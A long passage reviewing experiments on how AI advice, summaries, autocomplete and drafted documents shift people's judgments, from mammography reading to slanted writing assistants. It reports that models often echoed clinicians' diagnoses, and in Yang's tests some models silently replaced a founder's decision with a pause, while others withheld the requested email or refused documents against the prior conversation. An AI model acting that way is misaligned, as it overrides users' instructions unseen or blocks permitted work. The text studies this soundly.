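Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), found almost no difference between the orders. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's ratings, then with the ratings and a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The ratings resembled BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the number of altered cases in which the wrong rating misled a radiologist:

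| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Person first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Without heatmaps, the gap was four readings, with only one or two at each level of experience (two radiologists each at low, medium and high). If all the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 12 percentage points. With only six readers, the true uncertainty is larger. The true order effect could easily be as large as the six points in the X-ray study. But even if it were 12 points, most of the errors would have happened with the AI second too.

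The two rates also measure different things. The AI-first rate includes every radiologist who followed the wrong rating, some of whom might have made the same mistake alone, while the person-first rate includes only those who gave up a correct answer. Unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86%. If it was similar on the altered ones, about 155 of the 180 person-first readings began with a correct answer, and radiologists abandoned 39% of those answers after seeing the AI's rating. On the same assumption, about 25 of the AI-first readings would have been wrong even without the AI. A like-for-like comparison might therefore show more harm when the AI came second.

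Neither kind of anchoring would easily explain that result. Anchoring on the AI's rating should make the AI-first group follow more of its errors, and attachment to a first answer should make the person-first group follow fewer. Both predict a gap in the same direction, but the experiment found hardly any. A simpler explanation is that radiologists torn between two neighbouring categories defer to a system that is usually right, whether they see its rating before or after making their own. That can be reasonable, even though it led to mistakes when the researchers had altered the AI's ratings.

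The researchers' terms obscure this point. They call the AI-first errors automation bias and the person-first errors "anchoring-related revision bias", even though a radiologist who drops a first answer in favour of the AI's has not stayed anchored to that first answer.

Heatmaps roughly halved the errors in both orders, so they probably made the AI's wrong ratings less believable whether the radiologist saw those ratings first or second. But the heatmap phase always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The benefit is also smaller in the adjusted statistical models, where the odds of an error fell by 44% with the AI first and 39% with it second, compared with about 60% for both in the raw counts.

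As AuntMinnieEurope reports, half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI's error rate was far higher than a deployed system's would be. The study therefore can't show how often such errors happen in real screening.

### A language model as first or second opinion

The effect of order is harder to test fairly with a language model than with a mammography system, because a language model's answer can depend on what the clinician has already written. A mammography system gives the same rating whether or not the radiologist has already answered.

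In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The AI, a customised version of GPT-4, produced its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and commented on the differences. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group consulted it from the start. The other 43 first worked out their answers with ordinary reference sources, pasted them into the system along with the case, and then chose whether to keep or revise them.

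Physicians scored an average of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point gap. Before seeing the AI's output, the physicians who went first scored 75%, so the AI helped in either order.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most directly. On these, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). Unlike the veterinary radiologists, who stuck to their answers, the person-first group revised its answers after consulting the AI. Scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

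The AI was more accurate than the physicians, so stronger anchoring to its advice could explain some of the AI-first group's advantage. But the two groups also received different advice. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, and it often failed to do so. In a matched sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of person-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases.

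If a physician started with a wrong diagnosis, the AI could repeat it as a second opinion. The researchers call this the AI anchoring on the clinician, and connect it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. This effect could produce the AI-first advantage even if no physician was anchored. In a cleaner trial, the model would finish its assessment before receiving the physician's answers, and the physician would see that assessment only after committing to a diagnosis.

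Everett and colleagues assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, so the trial had 70 participants but fewer independent units for comparing the two orders. They also didn't add errors to the AI's output, so the trial can't show whether physicians follow wrong advice more often when it comes first.

### Where a summary appears on the page

People who search or shop online seldom write down an opinion before reading, but a website can show them an AI's summary either before or after other information.

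Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with no summary, summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable, and those that stressed harms made them 0.40 points less favourable.

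Moving the summary from the middle to the top increased the effect of the benefit version by 0.15 points and that of the harm version by 0.26. The effect of placement was significant for the two versions together (p = 0.021), but separately it was significant only for the harm version. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do (p = 0.20) or on their support for related policies (p = 0.59). If the overall effects average the two positions equally, a summary in the middle had between half and two-thirds as much influence as one at the top.

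Anchoring may explain the rest, but some participants may also have paid less attention by the middle of the page. Search engines also order results by estimated relevance, so readers have some reason to take the top one more seriously.

In *First Impressions*, the experiment on product summaries, 278 participants rated four Amazon products after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four user reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up". They measured a source's influence by how far ratings on a five-point scale moved towards it immediately after it appeared.

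*First Impressions* found that AI summaries moved attitudes by an average of 0.89 points when they came before user reviews and 0.39 when they came after. For willingness to buy, the figures were 0.82 and 0.38. User reviews had about the same influence in either position. Most of the effect of summaries shown first came from negative ones, which lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points. Positive ones raised them by only 0.3, perhaps because the seller's description had already made the product sound good.

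The researchers conclude that whatever people read first anchors them, and that only user reviews can overcome this effect. But their results could also arise if a shopper's rating were a weighted average of everything read so far. Suppose the description and the AI summary each have a weight of one, and the reviews have a weight of three. The summary makes up half of the average if it is read straight after the description but a fifth if it is read last, so its immediate effect is 60% smaller when it comes last. The reviews make up three-quarters if they come second and three-fifths if they come last, a drop of only 20%. The final rating is the same in both orders, so there is no anchoring.

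The AI summary in the experiment lost 57% of its immediate effect when it came second, close to the 60% for the imaginary shopper, so the pattern may show mainly that people trusted reviews more than the summary. Consistent with this, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful and moved more towards them when the two sources conflicted, although the researchers had predicted they would side with the AI. Only the final ratings, given after everyone had read both sources, can show whether the order had a lasting effect.

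### When the order matters

The order made the clearest difference in the X-ray study, on ambiguous, non-urgent findings. With 33 findings to check per image, a radiologist could give each one only a few seconds, and a red flag could easily settle a doubtful case. Going back over a finished list is tedious, which would also explain why the person-first group changed so little. The AI's influence was roughly 10 points when it came first and about six points lower when it came second. Some of that drop reflects radiologists' attachment to their own answers.

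In the mammography study, radiologists gave one important rating per patient, and the AI's rating was a direct alternative to it. Radiologists who had already answered still had to decide which of the two was right, and a plausible AI error persuaded them about as much as it would have before they answered. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, but its wrong advice still led them to give up some right answers. Writing their own list first did not clearly protect the military planners who used Weasel.

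In all these experiments, a person could go first quickly, because a rating takes seconds and a diagnosis takes minutes. A person who goes first on a letter or a project plan has to write the whole document, which may leave nothing for the AI to draft.

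## Experiments in which slanted writing suggestions changed stated opinions

With autocomplete, neither the person nor the AI clearly goes first. The person types a few words, the AI proposes the rest of the sentence, and the person accepts it or keeps typing. Refusing takes one keystroke, so the proposal power that Romer and Rosenthal described should be close to zero. Two experiments tested whether slanted suggestions could still change what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

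### A post about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to the question "Is social media good for society?" in a mock Reddit post. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write unaided, 508 with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 with one that criticised it.

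The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. About 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear in grey text, letter by letter, as if a co-author were writing it. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different one or ignore it.

To slant the suggestions, the software inserted a hidden instruction before the participant's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The model still produced text supporting the opposite view when a participant argued firmly for it, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for a continuation on the assigned side. Raters found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported that side, compared with 62% when the assistant was finishing a sentence the participant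 had begun.

To measure the effect on the posts, the researchers recruited 500 judges. Each judge read 25 sentences and marked whether each argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge read the same sentence, their labels matched 84% of the time.

People who wrote unaided argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that the assistant favouring social media made favourable sentences 2.04 times as likely, and that the critical one made critical sentences 2.0 times as likely. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% and critical ones from 38% to about 55%, increases of about 16 and 17 percentage points.

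### Suggestions accepted and time spent

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, accepted only 11.5% whole, and mixed their own words with the assistant's in the rest. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post.

Paid participants might accept a suggestion they disagree with to finish sooner. To check this, the researchers scored each sentence from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good) and compared people who took different amounts of time. The average gap between the assisted and unaided groups was 0.29 overall, 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

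Convenience therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. How much is hard to judge, because accepting suggestions makes a post quicker to write, so people who accepted many suggestions out of sincere agreement would also end up in the fast group.

Participants accepted more of the assistant's suggestions when it shared their view, but the researchers measured that view imperfectly. They did not want participants to commit to a position before writing, so they asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand. The assistant shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so it may have persuaded some of the participants who seemed to agree with it from the start.

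### Opinions after the writing

Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction.

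The two assisted groups differed only in the slant of the suggestions, so merely having an assistant can't explain why their opinions ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The suggestions shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations in each direction, so opinions moved roughly 40% as far as the text did.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose view the suggestions supported, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view they contradicted. Only 15% of the contradicted group denied that the assistant was knowledgeable. About 20% of that group thought the assistant had affected their argument, compared with 34% of the supported group.

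### The death penalty, standardised tests and felons' votes

Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people hold entrenched views on it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied more divisive topics, including the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for felons. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. In one example, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment.

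Attitudes again shifted towards the AI's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the slanted suggestions reported attitudes after writing that were almost half a point closer to that position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those of people who did not. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points, which is plausible for divisive questions, the shift would be about a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than the shift on social media.

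The second experiment also measured people's starting opinions better. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so nobody had to recall an earlier view after the assistant might have changed it. It also reports that the opinions of people who wrote without the AI did not shift, so writing an essay did not change opinions by itself.

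Williams-Ceci and colleagues added a comparison that the 2023 experiment lacked, in which some participants saw the assistant's suggestions as static text instead of autocomplete. The suggestions had a stronger influence as autocomplete than as static text.

The researchers also warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, a co-author of both studies, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. As in the earlier experiment, most participants were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News.

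### New arguments

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained points the writer had not considered. Changing one's mind in response to a good argument is reasonable. A writer who mistakes one-sided suggestions for a fair sample of the arguments will change their opinion too much, but the error is then a false belief about the source. Collins made the same argument about the student-grade experiment.

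Arguments can't be the whole explanation, because the same arguments changed opinions less when presented as static text than when suggested by autocomplete. The failure of the warnings also suggests this, since people who learn that suggestions are biased should discount them and change their opinions less. But participants may not have believed a warning about suggestions that looked balanced to them.

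Jakesch and colleagues give a weaker reason for doubting this explanation. They expected persuasion by argument to build up gradually, but the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence. However, the assistant could supply text for the first sentence too, so a post could favour that side before the writer's opinion had changed.

### Inferring an opinion from one's own words

According to self-perception theory, people without a settled view infer what they think partly from what they have done. Someone who has just written five sentences about cyberbullying may conclude that social media worries them. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, could produce the same shift in people who already had a view, because changing the belief removes the discomfort.

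In this line of research, people's opinions shift more toward what they write when they feel free to choose it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) found what it describes as a humanlike version of this pattern in GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The model rated Vladimir Putin more favourably after writing an essay in his favour, and the change was much larger when the prompt nominally let it choose which side to argue. Autocomplete leaves the choice with the writer, so the shift should be largest under that condition.

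Williams-Ceci and colleagues take the static-text result as evidence that the assistant works partly by getting people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. But suggestions at the cursor also arrive while the writer is deciding what to say, and they are harder to skim than a block of text. A cleaner test would show everyone the same suggestions at the cursor and disable the tab key for half the participants.

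Science News also reports that people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Accepted text can't have shifted their opinions, but they may still have written the AI's points in their own words.

### Attention steered to one side

*Reactive Writers* provides the best evidence that people do this. Its researchers, including three who worked on the 2023 experiment, interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each person's writing session during the interview. They also analysed the topics in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 data.

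One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The resulting post covered fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which the writer had intended to discuss. Another at first read each suggestion in full, but after about four sentences was pressing tab before reading to the end. Two interviewees disagreed with the suggestions and wanted to argue against them, so they kept writing about the subjects the suggestions had raised.

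The session logs fit these accounts. Participants with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on the post, with a suggestion on the screen for about 110 of those seconds. They took only about 7.5% less time than unaided writers, although about 31% of their text came from the AI. Judging suggestions apparently took up much of the time they saved on typing.

Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' final text. Text that users typed themselves on this topic made up about 7.5%. Across topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of typing something about it themselves.

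Some of that last association probably reflects participants' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had already written. Someone who began with loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about bullying and isolation. Unaided writers covered a broader range of topics than either group.

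A writing assistant can change people's opinions by steering their attention, without giving them any new argument. Most adults already know that social media connects distant friends and that it can be addictive. If the assistant keeps suggesting text about addiction, they think of addiction when they give their overall verdict in the survey.

### Going along with the survey

Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But when Jakesch and colleagues asked them what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions. The researchers also asked other questions between the writing task and the main opinion question. Someone who thinks the suggestions are balanced can't easily tell which answer the researchers want.

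The later experiments make this explanation even less likely. Static text shows the AI's position at least as openly as autocomplete does, so participants who wanted to go along with it could have done so just as easily in that group. A warning about bias makes the study's purpose much easier to guess, yet it had no detectable effect on the shift.

None of these comparisons shows whether opinions changed because of steered attention or self-perception, and both could affect the same person. The evidence rules out new arguments as the only cause and makes it unlikely that people merely wished to please.

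### Why this is more than anchoring on a number

A numerical anchor affects an answer given on the same scale, as when the pathologist who sees 32% records 27%. In the writing experiments, the assistant never proposed a rating. Participants chose one later, in a survey that contained no suggestions. The weight of advice can't be calculated here, because we can't measure the distance between a sentence about cyberbullying and a 3 on a five-point scale.

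Slanted writing suggestions most closely resemble anchoring as described by the selective accessibility account, in which an anchor brings supporting evidence to mind. An autocomplete system supplies that evidence, so the writer doesn't have to recall it.

The difference matters most for later drafts. If the shift in an approver's ideal lasts, the approver will see proposals with the same slant as moderate and balanced ones as slanted.

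### One sitting, for pay

That consequence depends on the shift lasting, and no study appears to have checked whether it does. Both experiments measured opinions in a survey after the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably transient. They later sent participants an explanation of the experiment and a balanced overview of the topic, which 1,469 people completed. This was responsible, but it would have made any later measurement of the shift unreliable.

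Naaman told Science News that as few as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. For an assistant to do that, the shift in opinion would have to last until polling day, despite everything else voters read and hear, and change votes as well as survey answers.

The participants in the 2023 experiment earned $1.50 for about six minutes of work, and their posts had no real audience. People who write under their own names for colleagues or voters have more reason to check that a text represents them. But participants used the assistant once, while many people now accept suggestions every day. The experiments don't show whether repeated exposure would add to the shift in opinion or teach people to resist it.

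There are also no independent replications. Naaman co-authored both experiments and *Reactive Writers*, which reuses the 2023 data in its session analysis.

### Chatbots with a point of view

Other researchers have tested slanted AI in conversation, where people read the AI's arguments but don't present them as their own. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing about its slant. Those who talked to a slanted chatbot shifted their opinions and budget allocations towards its side, whichever party they supported.

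*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) assigned 83 people to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or gave both sides. Of the 27 people with the disagreeing chatbot, 16 (59%) changed their opinions, compared with 9 of 29 (31%) with the balanced one. The difference is barely statistically significant. The rate with the balanced chatbot suggests that many people revise an opinion after any discussion of it.

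*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found no significant overall change in attitudes towards autonomous vehicles after people talked to AI agents (p = 0.397). This is weak evidence against the writing experiments because some of the agents adapted to the user's stance. Those agents would have pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

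### Help with no deliberate slant

In both writing experiments, the researchers told the AI assistants to take sides. Ordinary AI systems have no such instruction, though their output can still lean. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which factually accurate AI summaries of history, written in answer to neutral questions, shifted readers' opinions. Research on ordinary writing help has mostly measured whether it changes the position a text takes, rather than changes in opinion.

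For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to a small OpenAI model, to use as they liked. Twenty-eight used it lightly or not at all. Among those who relied on it heavily, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among the 45 people without access. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

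Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view on money and happiness, who would have written neutral essays anyway, may have been more willing to let the AI write. The fair comparison is between everyone with access and everyone without it. If light users wrote like the control group, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 people with access would be about half as large, around 34%. Another language model classified the essays as for, against or neutral, so its errors could also affect the result.

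A second test avoided self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Human experts had commented on the drafts, and the students had revised them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared the revisions.

The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went the same way. Even when told to correct only grammar, a model could alter the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model's version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and added that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Nobody had the chance to reject that edit, so the test measures what an AI proposes rather than what a writer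 would approve. The main measure captures changes in wording as well as in position.

How much AI editing changes an essay's argument depends on what the AI is asked to do. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), minimal AI editing polished the prose of student essays but preserved their line of argument. When the prompt asked for better structure, the AI added a clear thesis, counterarguments and rebuttals. An essay with an added rebuttal may still take the same side, but some of its reasoning is no longer the student's.

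### Writers who approved a stronger version of their opinion

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on unslanted writing help, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. For each of three political proposals, 1,501 British adults gave a rating from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph expressing their views. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version of the paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the whole paragraph. The writer acted as approver and could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

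Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were light. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time, even though they had already finished their own and choosing the AI's saved them no effort. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI versions. Across all the scales, distortion was about twice as large when the AI had only a rating or a list of reasons as when it had a full paragraph to rewrite, but rewriting a full paragraph still caused some distortion.

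Some of this difference could come from AI help conveying writers' opinions more accurately, since the experiment compares two texts and a clumsy paragraph can understate its author's opinion. Consistent with this, AI help made the writers who sounded least confident seem 18 points more confident, but added less than 3 points for those who sounded most confident. However, most writers said they did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme, and they approved text that did so.

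Abdulhai and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, with heavy AI users producing more neutral essays. This may be because the models received different information. Röttger's models were always given the writer's position and argued for it, whereas a person who asks for an essay on money and happiness may never state a position, and the model could then easily take a middle one. The two experiments also used different measures, so this explanation is only a guess.

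Röttger and colleagues also tested specific warnings in a follow-up with 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, once before editing and again before choosing a version. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

Changing the AI worked better, although telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several paragraphs and automatically picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's stance cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the chosen paragraphs sounded less confident and less clear, and the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. A developer who trains a model on what users prefer would therefore have little incentive to adopt this method.

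## Experiments in which a person approves a document the AI drafted

The writers in Röttger's experiment approved paragraphs that overstated their opinions, but a paragraph of opinion commits its writer to little. A letter that cancels an investment or tells a patient to stay at home has consequences as soon as someone sends it. People often make such decisions themselves and ask an AI only for the wording. Even then, the draft can change the decision, because the recipient acts on the text. A person who sends a letter that departs from what they decided has in effect made a different decision.

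### A letter that suspended what it should have cancelled

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) ran an experiment with 360 American adults on Prolific. Each participant managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup. They ranked their three best reasons for supporting it, then worked with an AI assistant to write and send a letter persuading six other potential investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement giving their reason, and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter.

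Yang scripted the replies of six versions of the assistant and randomly assigned each participant to one. One version drafted the cancellation. Another presented a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Three objected before drafting anything, and the last asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view first.

The whole letter appeared in the chat. Participants could send it, hold it or request changes, but they couldn't edit it themselves. The substituting assistant wrote a proper cancellation letter for anyone who said the letter should announce an exit, but a request for a different tone produced a tidier suspension letter.

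| What the assistant did | People | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Said afterwards that they wanted suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted the cancellation | 60 | 88.3% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Drafted a suspension instead | 60 | 11.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Asked whether to give its view | 61 | 60.7% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier work | 57 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
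| Questioned the decision in general terms | 60 | 55.0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Questioned it by citing the person's own top reason | 62 | 46.8% | 0% | 64.5% |

Of the 60 people who received the wrong letter, 45 sent it (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%), so the draft had a large influence even at the low end of the interval. The share of people who sent some letter hardly changed (86.7%, compared with 88.3% when the assistant complied), so a company that counted completed tasks would not have noticed the problem.

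Yang preregistered the experiment but later excluded 125 people who took part while the platform had a capacity problem, because many of them had finished suspiciously fast. Including them makes little difference to the results. With them included, 11.2% of people who had the substituting assistant sent a cancellation letter.

### Missing the change or agreeing with it

Someone who sent the suspension letter may not have checked it carefully enough to notice that it wasn't a cancellation. Or they may have noticed and decided that suspension was a better idea. Anchoring or a sensible second thought could have caused that change of mind.

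Afterwards, 34 of the 45 people who sent a suspension letter said they wanted suspension, and 11 (24%) said they wanted to cancel. Such mismatches were at least as common in the group whose assistant wrote the cancellation letter as instructed. In that group, 26 people later said they wanted suspension and only seven had sent nothing, so at least 19 of the 53 senders (36%) had sent a cancellation letter and then said they wanted suspension. This casts doubt on the explanation that the 11 never noticed their letter asked for suspension.

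Many people abandoned a decision that nobody had questioned. All 360 had chosen full withdrawal, so the story may have steered them to that choice, which would make it easy to give up. Having argued for the startup in public a few minutes earlier may also have changed their minds. Whatever the reason, the final question isn't a reliable measure of what people wanted when they pressed send.

The 43.3% also affects how to interpret the other 34 senders. If the same share of the substitution group would have come to want suspension anyway, that accounts for 26 of the 42 people in the group who wanted it, and the substituted letter would have added about 16 people, or 27 percentage points. Some of those 16 may have changed their minds when they read the letter, while others may have sent it unread and then inferred from it what they wanted, much as co-writing shifted people's attitudes in the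 earlier experiments. Yang measured intent only after people had sent the letter, so we can't tell these groups apart from the answers.

Participants' ratings of the assistant are better evidence that many missed the change. On a seven-point scale of how much the assistant tried to change their mind, they gave the substituting assistant 2.37 and the one that complied 2.57. The two also scored almost the same for questioning the decision. A person who realised the assistant had overruled a direct instruction would probably have rated it higher. Still, some might have noticed the new content but not seen it as persuasion, since the assistant never argued for it.

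At least seven people noticed, because they got the letter corrected. Correcting it took one message, so the effort of editing explains little of the result. Letting people edit the letter directly might have made them read it more closely, but participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could edit the flawed currency plan and mostly left the flaw in place. A cleaner version of Yang's experiment would ask people, just before they send the letter, what it does. Yang suggests a related test comparing embedding the alternative in the letter with offering it separately or asking for explicit confirmation.

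The participants had no real money at stake and no reason to suspect that an assistant would swap one decision for another. An investor with $10,000 of their own at stake might read the letter more carefully. The result is strong evidence that people can send a document that contradicts their instruction, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so at work.

### Objections that people could see

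Participants noticed the open objections, rating these assistants and the one that asked permission to advise between 3.90 and 4.60 for trying to change their minds. All four replies reduced the share of people who sent a letter, to between 47% and 61%, but every letter sent was a cancellation. Even with the most obstructive reply, four times as many people ended up with the letter they had asked for as with the silent substitution.

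Sending may have fallen mainly because of an added step rather than persuasion. None of the four replies included a draft, so participants had to do something more before they could send anything. Merely asking permission cut sending by 28 points, about as much as open resistance did. Citing the participant's own earlier reason made no detectable difference compared with a general challenge (8 points lower, confidence interval from 25 lower to 9 higher).

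Of the people who could choose whether to hear the assistant's view, 37 asked for it and 24 went ahead without it. Afterwards, 67.6% of those who asked wanted suspension, compared with 41.7% of those who didn't. The advice may have persuaded people, but those who were already wavering probably had more reason to ask for it.

### Models that replaced a decision unprompted

Yang devised the substituted letter, but language models also wrote such letters without being told to. In a companion test, each of six models spent ten turns helping a simulated founder work through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then concluded that the company should stay private and asked for an email telling the board. Yang ran this test 15 times per model.

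| Model | Replaced the decision | Withheld the email | Carried out the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

In 36 of the 90 runs, the model wrote an email that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to resume the listing later. Only nine emails stated what the founder had decided. GPT-5.4 and Gemini mostly replaced the founder's decision with a different one, which Yang's human participants did not report as interference. Claude and Kimi almost always withheld the email, which a user is very likely to notice.

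Yang proposes that the models prioritized their accumulated picture of the user over the latest instruction, which Yang calls "relational schema lock-in". A founder who has spent ten turns discussing how to go public seems to want to go public, and a pause fits that picture better than a cancellation.

Another scenario provides better evidence for that explanation. An executive who had removed an employee called Alex discussed the decision with the model for ten rounds, then asked for a document that went against the conversation, either an offer to reinstate Alex or an announcement that ruled that out. The models delivered a usable document in 197 of 270 runs. Five of the six models also received the same requests with no prior conversation and delivered a usable document in all 130 runs, so the conversation must have caused most of the refusals.

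It isn't clear that the conversation also caused the changes inside the documents. Yang found unrequested changes in 71 of the 197 documents (36%), mostly added apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language. DeepSeek altered 28 of its 29 reinstatement letters but only one of its 15 announcements. An apology is natural in an offer to someone the company has pushed out, so a model might add one even without the earlier conversation. The paper reports whether the models delivered documents without that conversation, but not what they wrote. Most of the changes left the central decision intact, unlike those in the board email.

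In both scenarios, a sudden reversal contradicts a long conversation. This setup is good for finding the behaviour but can't be used to estimate how common it is. The user in the Alex scenario gave no reason for the reversal, and an explanation might have changed the result. Newer models may also behave differently. But the tests do show that a drafter can replace the approver's decision without being told to.

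People sometimes want to be held to an earlier position. Yang also collected public accounts from AI users, and in one of them a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete section, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The founder's case differs because the founder had given no such standing instruction.

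### Doctors who edit replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a website, and some now use language models to draft the replies. The doctor hasn't fully decided how to respond before opening the draft, and so has to judge how urgent the problem is while checking the wording.

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer doctors to answer messages from invented patients, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies also covered much the same kinds of content as the drafts and differed clearly from the doctors' own.

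Much of that resemblance may be harmless. A busy doctor wouldn't write a paragraph of education about side effects, but has no reason to delete a good one. The omissions matter more. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include an instruction to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to mention an action the doctor would take. A doctor who edits such a draft has to remember to add the instruction. The doctors judged that the draft could cause severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one more, mostly because it was wrong about how urgent the case was.

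When doctors started from the AI's draft, their agreement on the content of a reply rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues see greater consistency as a possible benefit, but they suspect that doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model only to phrase their own. Two people who start from the same text will agree more even if both edit it carefully. Whether this agreement helps patients depends on whether the draft was right.

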